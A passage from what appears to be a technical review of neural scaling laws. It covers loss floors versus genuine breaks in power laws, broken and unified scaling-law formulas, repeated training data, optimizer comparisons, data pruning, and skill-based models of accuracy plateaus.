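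That decline may only reflect the fact that Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the total loss without subtracting a floor. Fitted that way, a true exponent of 1/3 would look like 0.18 when 55% of the loss is reducible and like 0.14 when 42% is. The small and large exponents could then describe the same curve, with no change of stage. Subtracting the floor would also raise γ, and so the prediction from text statistics, possibly to about 1/3. The two sides might then agree on the number but still disagree about its cause. The universality hypothesis would still require the short stories and the Wikipedia articles to have the same exponent once their floors are subtracted, while the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues allows them to differ.

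The two accounts also disagree about repeated text. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, argues that the number of training steps, not the amount of new data, limits the loss, provided the data are varied enough to estimate the gradients well. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, a second pass through the same text cannot reveal correlations hidden by that sample's random errors. Bordelon and colleagues saw overfitting in wide transformers, which favours the view that data are the limit, but their 5 million tokens may be too few to meet Liu's condition.

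## What the theories predict about bends, breaks and saturation

Most theories of scaling predict that the power law ends or changes exponent somewhere, but for different reasons. To test these predictions, we have to distinguish a break, where the exponent of the reducible loss changes, from the bend that the irreducible loss causes in a log-log plot of the total loss.

### Breaks and floors

Whether the reducible loss follows a power law can be tested without knowing the floor, by training networks with resources X, 8X, 64X and so on and measuring how much the loss drops at each step. The floor cancels out of these drops, and if the reducible loss is a power law with exponent α, each drop is 8^α times as large as the next. For example, losses of 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25 drop by 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The ratio is always 2, so α is 1/3 whatever the floor. If the floor were 2 and the exponent fell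 to 1/6 after the third network, the losses would be 6, 4, 3, 2.71 and 2.5, and the ratios would be 2, 3.4 and 1.4. The later drops are small, so variation between runs can easily hide the pattern.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) tested how well several formulas forecast the losses of five language models with 17 million to 1.1 billion parameters. It fitted each formula to the losses from smaller training sets and used it to predict the losses from larger ones. A plain power law was off by 0.6% to 1.7%. Adding a floor made the error 10 to 22 times smaller. Also allowing breaks reduced the error by at most another factor of 1.7, and in one case increased it. So most of the curvature in these loss curves came from the floor.

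### Where the bends should fall

On log-log axes, a sum of power laws can only flatten, because the term that falls most slowly eventually dominates. A floor or a second bottleneck therefore flattens the curve.

| Cause | Where the bend falls | What happens to the reducible loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D grows while N stays fixed | Where A/N^(α_N) = B/D^(α_D) | Flattens |
| Random starting weights in a network of limited width | Possibly before D reaches the width | Flattens |
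| Noise of variance σ² in the answers (kernel regression) | At D of about σ^(−2/b) | Exponent falls from b to b/(1+b) |
| Usable context reaches the model's window of W tokens | At D proportional to W^(2β) | Flattens |
| Training repeats the same text | After a number of passes that has to be fitted | Flattens, and may then rise |
| Width m grows while depth ℓ stays fixed | Where c_m/m = c_ℓ/ℓ | Flattens |
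| The list of skills ends | As the network nears the last skill | Steepens, then stops at the floor |
| Skill frequencies start to fall faster | At the rank where the frequencies change | Steepens |
| Features start to change noticeably | After about γ^(−1/(1−χ)) steps | Time exponent rises from α_t to χ |

The first bend can be very wide. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a model with a billion parameters reaches it at about 20 billion tokens. With these constants, the additive formula predicts that D must grow 160,000-fold for the local data exponent to fall from 90% to 10% of its starting value. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, an 81-fold increase is enough. Training one network size on a very wide range of data could therefore show which formula is right. Compute-optimal training avoids this bend by increasing N and D together.

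Atanasov and colleagues call the bend caused by random starting weights the onset of variance. It occurs even if the answers contain no noise, and averaging the predictions of several networks with different starting weights should remove it. Averaging would not remove the effect of noisy answers, because all the networks learn from the same ones. On harder tasks, which have a smaller b, it takes more examples for the noise to matter. With σ² at 0.01, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.2 moves the bend caused by noise from 10,000 examples to 10 billion.

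In the theory based on context, if the power law measured on short stories continues to hold, a window of 2,048 tokens would become the limit only with about 1,700 times as much data as those experiments used. How much reducible loss would remain depends on γ, the exponent for the value of longer context. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, cite an estimate that makes γ 0.12. A window of a million tokens would then leave about half of the excess entropy that remains at 2,048 tokens, compared with about an eighth if γ is 0.325, the value measured on short stories.

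Reused text has an upper limit to its value. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, restate a formula that Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023. If a model trains on U different tokens and then makes R extra passes over them, the passes are together worth

U·(1 + d·(1 − e^(−R/d)))

fresh tokens, where d is a fitted constant. If d were 10, four extra passes would be worth 3.3 fresh ones, and no number of extra passes would be worth more than ten. This formula can only level off, but a network that starts to memorize its text can get worse on new text. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues therefore added a term for overfitting. On the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, the new formula's forecasts missed by 0.8%, compared with 6.2% for the old one.

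Liu and Gore's formula, if it is right, predicts where width and depth become mismatched. Their constants for the Chinchilla runs put the best width at 64 times the depth, so the width and depth terms are equal when the width is 128 times the depth. A 24-layer network would therefore gain little from a width far above 3,100.

The end of the skill list is harder to detect than the table suggests. In the quantization model, a network that has learned n of n_max skills has a reducible loss proportional to

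n^(−α) − n_max^(−α)

For α = 0.4, the local exponent has already risen to 0.66 when the network has learned a tenth of the list. But the second term is a constant, so a fit with a free floor absorbs it. The fitted curve is a perfect power law with an exponent of 0.4 and a floor below the true one, and it matches the loss until the network runs out of skills and the loss abruptly stops falling. For text, nobody knows the true floor well enough to notice that the fitted one is too low.

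### Formulas built to fit breaks

Caballero and colleagues borrowed their formula in 2022 from astrophysics, where researchers commonly use smoothly broken power laws. For a resource X and a measure of performance y, it is

y = E + b·X^(−c₀) · Π_i (1 + (X/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

When X is well below d_i, the i-th factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect. When X is well above d_i, the factor is close to (X/d_i)^(−c_i), which adds c_i to the exponent. The constant f_i sets how gradual the change is. A negative c_i can make the curve flatten or even rise, as in double descent, where the error rises and then falls again as a network grows.

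The formula gave the best forecasts on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. Most of these tasks measure error rates on benchmarks, where breaks matter more than in the loss of language models. On ten BIG-Bench tasks, allowing breaks reduced the forecasting error of a power law with a floor by up to a factor of nine, but increased it on three.

These successes are weak evidence about causes. A power law with a floor has three constants, and every break adds three more. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve. The formula also can't be used to predict a break from data far before it. In an experiment with four-digit addition, performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, but the researchers could forecast the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples.

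The unified law of 2026 covers several resources at once. It combines a broken power law, in which the location of a break in one resource can depend on the others, with a separate limit for each resource and constants for the best and worst possible performance. Its forecasts were the best in 14 of 23 image comparisons and 8 of 9 language comparisons. On the losses of the Chinchilla models, its error was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the additive formula. The additive formula already includes a floor, so a floor can't explain the difference. The exponents may change, or N and D may interact, which would fit the finding of Barkeshli and colleagues that the exponent for data varied with network size.

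Caballero, Jaini and colleagues prove that their law can approximate any continuous curve, and so can the simpler versions they compared it with. Its better forecasts must therefore come from the restrictions it places on how the terms combine. But all its constants come from fitting, and even in a simulation without noise, it could forecast beyond a break only if some of the fitted points were close to that break.

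### Bends in recent pretraining runs

Ferbach and colleagues used several optimizers to train transformers with 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters on web text, at 20 tokens per parameter. The largest models took roughly 3,000 times as much compute as the smallest. They fitted the final losses with a floor shared by all the optimizers plus two power laws in compute C for each one. They call this a broken power law, but because it is a sum, the curve can only flatten as C grows. It also has four adjustable constants per optimizer besides the floor, so a good fit does not show that both power laws are necessary.

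The differences between the optimizers are more informative. AdamW, the standard optimizer, needed up to 1.4 times the compute of the paper's new method to reach the same loss, and the new method's advantage persisted or grew with scale. Muon's advantage, by contrast, shrank. A constant advantage of 1.4 would shift the curve without changing its slope, lowering the reducible loss by about 6% at every scale if α_C is 0.178. An advantage that changes with scale means the curves have different slopes, even with the same data and architecture.

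A bend in a single curve could therefore come from training settings that suit small networks better than large ones. Ferbach and colleagues searched for the best learning rates in networks with up to 24 attention heads and extrapolated them to the two largest sizes. If the extrapolation were slightly wrong, those two networks would have too high a loss, and the curve would seem to flatten. Differences in shape are a less likely cause, because the five largest networks all had a width of 85 to 90 times their depth.

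Other recent fits have similar problems. The fit for the Farseer models leaves out 80 runs, and the fits for short stories include no floor. None of these results establishes a break in the reducible loss of language models or rules one out at larger scales.

### Choosing the data

All the exponents so far assume that the training examples are a random sample. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, asked whether choosing examples better could change the law. They returned to the teacher and student perceptrons of the 1990s, where the student's error falls as 1/D when the examples are random. Each random example teaches the student less than the last, because most examples are far from the boundary between the two answers, and a student that roughly knows the boundary already gets them right.

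They trained a probe network briefly, used it to rank the examples by their distance from its boundary, and trained a new student on only the closest ones. If they always kept the same fraction, the error fell exponentially at first and then returned to a power law with exponent 1. If they kept a smaller fraction as the collection grew, the error fell at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, and the information from each new example approached a constant of one nat. (When data are scarce, it is better to keep the easy examples, which teach the student roughly where the boundary is.)

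The exponential applies to the number of examples the student trains on, not to the larger collection they come from, so it saves training compute but not data collection. It also requires a perfect ranking, which in the theory means ranking by the teacher's own boundary, and that is what the student is trying to learn. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24% of a large collection brings no further gain. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%, and in both cases the power law returns once the limit is reached.

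In experiments with image classifiers on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and the larger ImageNet, error fell faster than a power law, though only over the measured range. On SVHN, the quality of the ranking had the predicted effect. A power law limited the error when the probe had trained for only four passes through the data, but not when it had trained for 40. Most rankings that worked on small datasets did poorly on ImageNet. Even with the best ones, only about 20% of the images could be discarded without loss, perhaps because people had already selected the images carefully.

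*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score examples individually are generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less, and so cannot beat power-law scaling. This is compatible with the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, in which every imperfect ranking has a smallest fraction of the data that is useful to keep. Selecting data with such a ranking can still improve the constant in front of the power law, but not the exponent at large D.

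### Plateaus in accuracy

Benchmark scores can also level off without a break in the loss. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) proposes a model in which a network learns concepts from texts and then builds skills from the concepts. The number of concepts it can hold is proportional to N. It can learn from a text only if it is missing exactly one of the text's concepts. Learning that concept may leave it missing only one concept in other texts, and the process continues until no such text is left.

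Some error-correcting codes recover lost symbols by the same procedure, so Nayak and Varshney could use results from coding theory to calculate how many concepts the network learns. For a fixed amount of compute, a small network has more text than it needs, and a large one stops learning new concepts early. Nayak and Varshney prove that N and D should grow in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found. But the proof assumes that all concepts are about equally common. In the quantization model, where some skills are much rarer than others, the best D grows faster than N.

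The skills come in levels of difficulty. Two skills on the same level become linked if they occur together often enough in the training data, and the network can combine any skills that a chain of links connects. As in percolation, a large connected group appears only when the average number of links per skill, c, exceeds 1. The share of skills in that group, s, satisfies

s = 1 − e^(−cs)

If a task needs four skills of the same level, the network succeeds with probability at least s⁴. This lower bound is 0% at c = 1, 12% at c = 1.5 and 78% at c = 3. Harder skills need more joint occurrences to form a link, so they reach the threshold at a larger scale.

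A task that mixes skills from neighbouring levels therefore improves smoothly, but one whose skills fall into separate groups improves in jumps with plateaus between them. In one example with 100 levels, 40% of the task depends on skills around level 20, another 40% on skills around level 60, and the rest on skills around level 95. Accuracy on this task should level off near 40% and again near 80%.

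Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau indicates that another jump may be possible. But accuracy also levels off when a task contains no harder skills, so one cannot tell from the score alone whether another jump is possible. Their only evidence that language models have been plateauing is a blog post and a magazine article. They derive only a lower bound on the loss, and measured losses are well above it, so their model does not predict whether the pretraining loss bends when accuracy does.
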